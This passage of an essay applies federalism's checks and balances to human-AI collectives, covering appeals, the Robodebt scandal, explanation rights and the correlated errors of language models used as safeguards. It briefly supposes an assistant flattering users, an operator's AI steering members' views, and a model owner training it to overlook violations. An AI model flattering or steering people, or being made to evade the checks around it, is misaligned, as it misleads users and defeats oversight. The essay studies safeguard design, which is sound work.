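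Others look at whether the person had real alternatives. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain how people adjust their desires to what they can get. If Ines's bank had stopped dealing with customers directly, she might have come to prefer delegating in the same way. Outsiders can check which options she had without knowing her thoughts. But she could have had good alternatives that the assistant taught her to dislike. Having few options also does not always make a choice inauthentic. Sharma and colleagues think even a prisoner can understand their situation and act on their own values.

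Philip Pettit holds that people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them, meaning power its holder can use at will without answering to those it affects. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes. Pettit (2011) adds that people cannot free themselves by learning to want only what they are allowed, or by charming whoever is in charge. Under this test, whatever Ines wanted, the company dominated her from the moment it could alter her assistant's advice as it pleased, even before it did so.

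Krook applies similar reasoning to an AI system that does act in everyone's best interests, like a guardian for adults who cannot manage their own affairs. He compares people who would accept such a system to the "happy slaves" whom American slaveholders described when they defended slavery. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. That claim is hard to prove and stronger than his argument needs. Douglass's reply supports a narrower point, that people who hold power over others are poor judges of whether those others are content. A company that cites its own survey of satisfied users has the same conflict of interest.

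Pettit's test can miss harm that nobody chose. An assistant might start flattering users because they reward flattery, even if they control it democratically and can change it whenever they like. Users could notice that problem by reflecting, so the tests are more useful together. A collective can write rules about alternatives and arbitrary power, because outsiders can check whether the center follows them, but it has to leave reflection largely to each person.

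A collective could also test whether AI assistants are influencing its members' views before it treats their consent as valid. Suppose it plans a vote on giving the AI more power. Several months earlier, it randomly assigns 1,000 willing members to the operator's assistant and 1,000 to an independent one. If 60 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second then support the change, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Members would still have to compare what the two assistants had told their users to work out which one had steered them.

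## Umpires: courts, appeals and human review

Members who can show that an assistant has steered them still need somebody with the power to stop it. Federations usually give this job to a court. An umpire, the body that rules on disputes between units and center, must be able to find out what happened, and it should not depend on either side for its appointments or money. Its rulings must also cover everyone in the same position as the person who complained. Otherwise the center can lose a case, cancel one person's debt and keep treating everyone else as before, as Australia's government did for more than two years.

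### How courts moved three federations

The first three judges of Australia's High Court had helped draft the constitution. They assumed that it reserved some matters to the states, so they read federal powers narrowly. By 1920 all three had died or retired. That year, in the Engineers' case, a union wanted a federal tribunal to settle its dispute with hundreds of employers, including sawmills owned by the government of Western Australia. The court allowed this, and held that judges should give each federal power its full ordinary meaning without first reserving any matters to the states. Later rulings for the federal government built on this method.

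In Canada, by contrast, the courts favoured the provinces. Until 1949 Canada's final court of appeal was the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London. It read the federal power over trade narrowly, largely confined the federal power over unlisted matters to emergencies, and read the provinces' power over "property and civil rights" broadly. In 1937 it struck down a federal unemployment insurance scheme, so the 1940 transfer needed a constitutional amendment. Neither Ottawa nor the provinces could pack or bully judges in London, though critics complained that the judges knew little about Canada. Pierre Trudeau, later prime minister, suggested in the 1960s that without their rulings Quebec might already have left Canada.

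The US Supreme Court has both limited and allowed federal regulation of the economy. In 1918 it struck down a ban on shipping goods between states if children had helped make them, and in 1935 and 1936 it blocked parts of President Franklin Roosevelt's economic program. Roosevelt won reelection by a landslide and in February 1937 proposed adding as many as six justices to the Court. That April the Court upheld a federal labor law by five votes to four. It did not rule again that a private activity was beyond Congress's power over trade until 1995. Historians disagree about how much Roosevelt's threat mattered, because the justice who cast the deciding vote had changed sides in a related case before Roosevelt announced his plan.

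The relevant words of all three constitutions stayed the same while their meaning changed. A collective that lists the decisions its AI is not allowed to make should therefore care as much about who will interpret the list as about what is on it.

### Does the center's court favor the center?

Vaubel (2014) argues in *The Breakdown of the Rule of Law in the Euro-Crisis* that central courts tend to favor central authority, even when nobody pressures them. Lawyers who specialize in European Union law mostly believe in European integration, so the EU's Court of Justice draws its judges from people who already lean that way. Judges also get more important cases when more powers move to their level of government.

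Vaubel's evidence on the EU court comes from a dataset of 3,176 legal issues over eleven years. On 199 of them, the member governments on balance opposed the European Commission, and the court agreed with the Commission on 137 (69 percent). Vaubel also compared the highest courts of 41 countries. In federal states, the central government had a larger share of public spending where the constitution strongly protected judges' independence. He concludes that judges centralize power because they are free to do so.

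The figures have other possible explanations. The Commission has expert lawyers and may simply argue the law better, while a government may defend a policy it cares about even when its case is weak. Countries that want a strong center may also want strong courts. And spending is a poor measure of who decides, as Dardanelli and colleagues showed. There are also counterexamples. American presidents appointed the justices who blocked Roosevelt's program, and Canada's prime minister chooses the judges of its Supreme Court, but the court has not undone the provinces' gains.

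National courts sometimes resist too. *European integration and national courts* reports that many accept the supremacy of EU law only with reservations. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court held that the European Central Bank had exceeded its powers with a huge bond-buying program, and that the EU court had failed to police it. *New judicial federalism* notes that courts in the Czech Republic, Denmark and Italy had already challenged the EU court or threatened to. But the bond-buying continued after the German parliament said it was satisfied with the bank's explanations.

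Vaubel proposes a separate "Subsidiarity Court" to settle disputes about the division of powers, with judges from the highest courts of the member states. These judges would gain nothing by moving powers to the center, though they might lean toward the states. A collective could similarly have its members choose a panel that rules only on whether the AI may make a decision at all.

When a company sets up its own umpire, the scope of the umpire's rulings matters a great deal. Meta, the owner of Facebook, pays for an Oversight Board through a trust, which gives the board some independence. The board's decisions on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. In 2021 users sent the board more than a million appeals, and it published 20 decisions.

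### The right to an explanation

A right to appeal is of little use without a right to know how the decision was made. A person may receive only a refusal, whereas a member state can read the federal law it objects to.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision about them rests on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, has legal or similarly serious effects, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system must explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The uses covered include credit scoring (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

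It is unclear when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), lawmakers kept the act's general start date of August 2, 2026 when they amended the act this summer. Article 86 falls under that date, so formally the right already exists. But the amendment postponed the sections on high-risk systems, including the one that defines them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the systems relevant here. A lender could argue that until then no system legally counts as high-risk and nobody can use the right. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. Raposo, a critic who thinks the act demands too much, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has only given itself more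 time.

The GDPR already entitles people in the EU to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions such as those in the SCHUFA case. The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency said that explaining the assessment would reveal trade secrets.

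The court ruled that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the agency had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides what the person may see.

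### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began using software to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only a yearly total. The software divided the total by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose Mia earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits in the second half, correctly reporting no income. The software wrongly assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including the 13 when she had no work. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights. The department asks her to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years ago. If she cannot, it demands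 A$5,850 that she does not owe.

Officials had used averages before, but rarely, and usually with other evidence that the income was regular. A summary of the later inquiry, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes what they knew before the launch. In 2014 their department found that just over 95 percent of debts based on averages differed from those its staff worked out by hand. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, advised that the method might not comply with it. The proposal sent to ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and promised "no change" in how officials calculated overpayments.

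People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many who did won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an average could not prove a debt, and he did so again four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the tribunal rejected debts based on averages in 431 cases and accepted them in 114. Those 114 decisions did not examine whether the law allowed averaging.

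The scheme carried on because these rulings settled only the individual cases. The tribunal's first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions. If the government had appealed, the case would have moved to the second tier, where the result would have become public, so it suited the government better to accept the loss. The departments did not appeal against Carney's 2017 rulings, and they dropped an appeal in a 2018 case that would have exposed the problem. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's appeals branch, told the inquiry that she had not read the March 2017 ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that she said nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. In September 2017 Carney learned that his appointment would not be renewed. The inquiry found too little evidence to conclude that this was an attempt to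 avoid scrutiny.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, could have looked at the whole scheme but depended on the departments for information. In 2017 officials at first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then sent it with a false explanation. The Ombudsman's report relied on their assurance that the scheme was lawful, and ministers quoted the report to defend the scheme. In 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a section questioning the scheme's legality, then removed it after the head of the department objected.

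Federal courts were harder to avoid, since their judgments are public. When Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, the department recalculated her debt within days, which helped it avoid a ruling on averaging. Deanna Amato sued that June. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that the method was unlawful. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November. It then conceded Amato's case, and it closed the scheme in June 2020. By then it had wrongly taken more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

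The legal scholar Marc Galanter described this strategy in 1974. A party that is often in court can settle the cases it might lose and fight those it expects to win, so the published law shifts in its favor. A person with one debt just wants it gone, whereas in disputes between a state and a federal government, both sides expect to meet in court again and care about the precedent.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt demands. It made 57 recommendations, including that the tribunal's successor publish important welfare decisions, that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that outside experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle,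 but two years later a national welfare council said the government had not carried them all out, according to Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had corruptly misled colleagues preparing the proposal and another had corruptly misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either official for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

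The software only did division. The EU's AI Act would probably not cover it, because the act's definition of AI leaves out programs that only apply rules written by people.

### Who appeals, and what reviewers catch

The 545 tribunal rulings on averaging amount to about one for every 700 people who wrongly lost money. Disadvantage, disability or distress kept some people from disputing even the first letter, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

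There is better data on American health insurance, although software's role in its decisions varies. The research group KFF found that private Medicare plans for older people refused 3.2 million requests for treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals and won, at least in part, 81.7 percent of the time. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the refusals that nobody appealed were probably sounder. But if even a quarter of those would have been overturned, about 700,000 requests were wrongly refused and never appealed.

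People find it easier to object together. In August 2020, after the pandemic had canceled exams, an algorithm set English students' grades, and nearly 40 percent were lower than their teachers had recommended. The students all got their results on the same day, compared them and protested. The government dropped the algorithm within four days. Robodebt's letters arrived one at a time, and many recipients felt ashamed.

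Michigan offers unusually direct evidence on human reviewers. Between 2013 and 2015, the state used a computer system to accuse people of unemployment fraud. The state's unemployment agency later checked 62,784 of these findings. It found errors in 85 percent of the 40,195 made by the computer alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff were involved. Staff may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure their effect exactly. They probably caught many errors, but they still wrongly accused thousands of people.

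Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. In experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's, so blind faith in machines may not be the main reason. Lack of time and of independent information, as at Cigna, may matter more, and a collective can give its reviewers more of both.

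Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object that people's rights are "triggered only after the harm occurs", which is true even of a good appeal. They want bodies such as tenant councils to be able to refuse an algorithmic system before anyone uses it on their members. That would suit a housing cooperative, but not someone applying alone for a loan, who has no such body to act for them.

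### When AI drafts the appeal and advises the judge

AI can write an appeal in minutes, which could greatly help people who now give up. It could also overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose a center makes 100,000 unfavorable decisions a month, 1 percent of people appeal, and its staff spend an hour on each appeal. If AI raises the share to 30 percent and the staff stays the same size, they will have two minutes for each appeal.

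The center will then want AI to review the appeals too. This might work well for catching missing documents and arithmetic errors, and AI could give every file the hour of review that people cannot. But a model that reviews its own decision may well repeat its mistake. The center also controls what information the reviewing system gets, as the Australian departments controlled what the Ombudsman saw.

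Grouping the appeals would make better use of human time. AI could sort 30,000 appeals into perhaps 40 kinds of complaint, and a human panel could hear a few of each and apply its ruling to the rest. Members would need a way to challenge the sorting, since a serious complaint could be sorted into a group of trivial ones. AI could also read all 13,000 of a tribunal's yearly decisions and report that one method kept losing. Bundy's excuse would no longer work, though someone would still have to be given a duty to act on the report.

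A center that wanted to avoid precedents could use the same tools to predict which appeals threatened its whole system and settle those before a ruling. An umpire could resist this if it published settlements and could rule on a question of general importance even after the person who raised it had accepted an offer.

Judges already use software to help them decide. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a secret risk score when sentencing, as long as they did not rely on it alone. The Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me* notes that the court allowed this while acknowledging the tool's opacity, and proposes that an identifiable person review every life-altering AI decision and record the reasons. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings containing serious errors and admitted that their staff had used AI to draft them.

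Better models will make fewer errors of that kind, but they may still judge differently from people. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that earlier researchers had given to American federal judges. The model's rulings followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas the judges had done roughly the opposite. People might prefer the model when they face a hostile official, but a human judge when the rules did not foresee their case. If every judge took advice from one model, its interpretation of a disputed rule would become the law in practice without being argued in open court. Judges could limit this by writing down a provisional view before reading the advice.

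Automation makes a ruling easier to apply widely. An umpire that finds a method unlawful could order the center to rerun every decision that used it and repay whatever it had wrongly taken, without waiting for each person to appeal. The center would need to have kept the records, and the umpire would need its own technical staff to check the results.

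## Combining safeguards, and what happens when all depend on the same AI

An umpire can only rule on violations that somebody notices and reports, and the center may ignore the ruling unless voters or parties would punish it for doing so, or members would leave. *The Robust Federation* (Bednar, 2008) offers a general theory of how safeguards work together.

### Three ways to cheat

Governments can cheat on a federal bargain in three ways. The central government can encroach on the states' powers. States can shirk their duties, as many did when they failed to pay Congress in the 1780s, or shift burdens onto one another, as when one state's factories pollute a river that flows into the next.

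All three could happen in a human-AI collective. The operator might start choosing members' insurance for them. One member might skip her turn at checking the AI's decisions. Another might have his AI agent reserve every convenient delivery slot and leave his neighbors the rest.

No single safeguard is enough. In *A Political Theory of Federalism*, Bednar, Eskridge and Ferejohn (1999) doubt that courts alone could restrain a national government, because people tend to see a national court as serving that government. They would divide power within the national government, so that its parts rarely agree to encroach on the states, and use courts to restrain the states.

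Bednar's *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment* uses a model to show that voters can even encourage encroachment. Suppose a federal government needs a score of 8 to win reelection. Its own tasks reliably earn it about 7, so it will lose. If it takes over a state matter that it handles worse, it will score only 4 on average. But results there depend more on luck and on the state's own work, so any score from -2 to 10 is equally likely. The government now has a one in six chance of passing 8, so it encroaches even though voters should expect a worse result. A company whose contract to run a collective is about to expire could have the same motive.

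### How safeguards can make up for one another

In the chapter *Coverage* (2008), Bednar argues that the safeguards together should cover every kind of cheating. Dividing power at the center makes encroachment harder but does nothing about the polluted river. Likewise, a rule that a human must approve every dismissal restrains the operator but not the member who takes all the delivery slots.

Combined safeguards also need penalties of different strengths. Bednar (2008), in *Complementarity*, compares a court to a flyswatter and retaliation between governments to a hammer. Under the Articles of Confederation, the American states could only retaliate, which did too much harm to use against everyday violations, so states got away with them. In a human-AI collective, an order to restore one person's account could deal with a small violation, and members could leave en masse as a last resort if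 the operator ignored such orders.

Finally, one safeguard should be able to act when another misses something. *Redundancy* (Bednar, 2008) describes a safeguard as something that observes behavior and imposes a penalty when what it observes crosses a threshold. Its observations may be wrong, or its threshold may be in the wrong place, often because it mainly serves another purpose. Adding safeguards can reduce missed violations, but safeguards can also punish governments that have done nothing wrong, and if this happens too often, members will want to leave.

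In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, each safeguard misses 20 percent of violations and wrongly objects to 5 percent of legitimate decisions, and the safeguards' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Violations missed | Legitimate decisions penalized |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard | 20% | 5% |
| Three, and any one can act | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Three, and two must agree | 10.4% | 0.7% |

A collective could use both of the last two rules. Any one safeguard could pause a decision for a few days, since a mistaken pause does little harm, but removing the operator would take two safeguards.

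### Councils as a further safeguard

*Committed to Coordination* (Schnabel, 2017) adds regular meetings between governments to Bednar's list. When a problem crosses state borders, the central government has a reason to impose its own solution unless the states can agree on one first. In 2007, Swiss cantons kept the federal government from stepping in by agreeing to harmonize compulsory schooling. Canada's council of provincial education ministers, which mostly issues statements and reports, could not stop the federal government from largely deciding how much it would pay for second-language teaching and on what conditions.

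In Schnabel's data on 235 councils in eight federations, the federal government chairs or provides the staff for 77.8 percent of the councils it belongs to. Either role lets it decide when the council meets and what it discusses.

Schnabel's *Intergovernmental Councils and the Stability of Federal Systems* compares four fiscal reforms. In Germany and Switzerland, where the federal government did not dominate the councils, federal and regional governments worked out the reforms together. In Australia and Canada, the federal governments largely designed the agreements themselves and later failed to keep them. Four cases cannot prove that the councils caused these different outcomes. Germany's states could also have vetoed their reform in the federal legislature, so the council may have worked well because the states had this second safeguard.

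A members' association could fill this role in a collective if it met without the operator. It would also need its own staff and software, because an operator whose AI prepared the agenda would hold much of the chair's power.

### Why federations centralized anyway

The theory seems to conflict with the evidence. The six democracies that Dardanelli and colleagues studied have most of these safeguards, yet five centralized, and differences in constitutional design had no significant effect on how much they centralized.

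One possible explanation is that safeguards are supposed to let the balance of power change. In *Constituting the Robust Federation*, Bednar (2008) wants them to prevent manipulation "while admitting beneficial adjustments". By this standard, safeguards succeed if they hold the union together and block changes that lack consent, as Switzerland's referendums may have done.

This defense could excuse almost any outcome, since every change that the states accept counts as a success. A better test would count how many of the changes the states opposed went through anyway. Australia's takeover of income tax in 1942 was one such change, and the courts, the voters and the party system all failed to reverse it. Schnabel's approach is a step toward this test because it distinguishes solutions that governments design together from those the central government imposes.

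Another explanation is that safeguards work only while the public supports them. Voters are a safeguard, parties follow voters, and judges rarely depart far from majority opinion. When most people want the central government to act, all of these safeguards can fail at once. Canada fits this explanation because many of its citizens wanted strong provinces.

The two explanations are compatible, but the second is more troubling for a human-AI collective, because the collective's safeguards could all depend on one AI model that a single company can change overnight. A federation's safeguards also share a dependence, to some extent, on public opinion, but no one controls public opinion completely.

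### Safeguards that fail together

If three safeguards each miss 20% of violations and their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the same violation is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8 in 1,000. If they always fail on the same violations, they miss 200 in 1,000, as many as one safeguard would miss alone.

Most real cases should fall in between. Suppose none of the three safeguards can recognize 100 of the 1,000 violations, and each misses another 100 for unrelated reasons. Each safeguard still misses 20 percent, but only about 101 violations get past all three. Adding more safeguards with the same blind spot would not bring that number below 100.

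A collective might protect a member with an assistant that warns them, a delegate that votes on their behalf and a system that advises the umpire on complaints. If all three safeguards run on one model, and that model classifies a harmful clause in the new membership terms as routine, the assistant won't mention the clause and the delegate will vote for it. When the few members who read the clause themselves complain, the system will advise the umpire to reject the complaint.

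Someone could also cause such a failure on purpose. Bednar argues, in remarks reported by the University of Michigan's Ford School, that authoritarian rule depends on aligning institutions, parties and the public behind one authority, and that federalism makes this harder by creating more centers of power. A shared model would undo this protection, since one update could affect every safeguard.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

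*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models tested on questions with more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

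Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often in their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since good models would all be marked wrong for giving the correct answer. Some wrong answers are also easier to choose by mistake than others, for people as well as models.

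Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about one applicant in 300 would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about one in five got none. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too. But applying to more firms helped applicants much less than the number of firms would suggest.

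Research from 2026 gives similar results for forecasting. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten AI agents running on the same model traded on the answers to 50 questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The number of independent forecasters that such a group is worth is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

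where n is the size of the group and ρ the average correlation. For these ten agents it comes to about 1.4. The group was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters typically have error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would be equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.5. But the human figures come from earlier research on other questions, and some events surprise everyone, so the true gap could be smaller.

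Programming tests are closer to the work of a safeguard, because a program either handles a case correctly or fails. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Majority voting among the models' programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single one. Changing the prompting strategy made almost no difference. If that holds outside programming, a collective cannot turn one model into several safeguards by instructing one copy to act as a delegate and another as a judge.

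Voting can even make matters worse. *RAL2M* (2026), which concerns AI in customer service systems, warns that several weaker models that make similar errors can outvote a stronger model that is right. This is another reason to let a single safeguard pause a decision.

People who work separately also make some of the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked students at two universities to write 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would happen by chance. Human safeguards are therefore not fully independent either, though judging by the forecasting figures, they are more independent than AI models.

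### How few suppliers there are

A collective has fewer real alternatives than there are models. Kim and colleagues mention a leaderboard with over 2,000 models, but many are variants of a few common ones. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88 percent of business use of language models through APIs. Market shares change quickly, and businesses are not the only users, but a collective that chose models from these three companies for five safeguards would have to use at least one company more than once.

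Competing AI companies also rely on some of the same suppliers. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for hours. Members who relied on one assistant to check the other might have lost access to both at the same time.

### What independence would require

Different brand names are weak evidence of independence, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software. Developers train on overlapping public data, build on the same base models or copy one another's outputs, and evaluate their models with the same tests. The paper therefore recommends measuring independence and repeating the measurement after every update. A collective could do this by planting 100 known violations. If two independent safeguards each missed 20, about 4 violations would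 get past both. If 15 got past both, the second safeguard would be adding very little.

Using models with separate owners protects against a different danger than using models trained on separate data. Two models trained on the same data may make the same unintentional errors, but if unconnected companies control them, one company cannot steer both. Better technology could reduce the unintentional errors. A single model that missed only 0.5 percent of violations would do better than the three independent safeguards that together miss 0.8 percent. But the 0.5 percent figure would be unreliable if the model's owner caused the violations and could train the model to overlook them.

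Some checks should not use AI. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a design for managing investments with AI agents, warns that 21 methods overseen by agents running on the same model could become "a single hidden bet". It recommends using models from several developers and including fixed mathematical procedures. A collective could recalculate everyone's pay with a simple program that follows the published formula, but that would not show whether the formula was fair. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that even a large group of models judges work against a specification it did not write and cannot question.

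People have to judge the rules themselves. Members chosen by lot could hear witnesses and read original records, as a jury does. They would have to do some of this without their AI assistants, because asking the shared model to summarize the evidence would bring back the dependence the panel was supposed to avoid.

### What it costs, and who can afford it

Suppose a collective makes 10 million decisions a month. Having a second model check each one for a cent would cost $100,000 a month. Having people spend ten minutes on each decision would take over 10,000 full-time staff, but about ten could review one decision in every thousand.

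Such a sample would catch a widespread problem. If an unlawful method affected 1 percent of decisions, the reviewers would see about 100 examples a month. But if the operator punished 50 people who were organizing a protest, using one decision against each, the sample would have about a 5 percent chance of including any of those decisions. Members would therefore still need a right to demand a review.

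Checks also take time. A collective could let reversible decisions take effect at once and review them afterward, and delay only irreversible ones, such as deleting someone's records. In a fast-moving market, though, even a short delay on a few decisions could lose business to a rival.

Competition could drive careful collectives out of business even when their safeguards are worth the money. Suppose safeguards cost 3 a year and prevent a disaster that would cost 200 and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The safeguards prevent an average loss of 4 a year. But over ten years, about 82 percent of the collectives without safeguards would have no disaster, and each would have saved 30, which it could use to undercut the careful ones on price. The incentive to skip safeguards is stronger if the operator saves the 3 while the members bear most of the 200.

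Competition also encourages collectives to use the same model. If no combination of models beats the best single model on ordinary work, each collective has a good reason to use that model for everything. Members might choose a more careful collective if they could recognize one, for example from published results of tests with planted violations.

A legal minimum would make rivals in the same country pay the same cost. Aviation shows that an industry can thrive under such rules. The Airbus A320, one of the best-selling airliners ever, has two kinds of flight control computer, which different companies built around different processors. Regulators require manufacturers to make catastrophic failures extremely improbable, so Airbus's competitors could not save money by ignoring that risk.

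Yet Boeing, under pressure to compete with a new version of the A320, gave its 737 MAX an automatic system that could push the nose down on a signal from a single sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.
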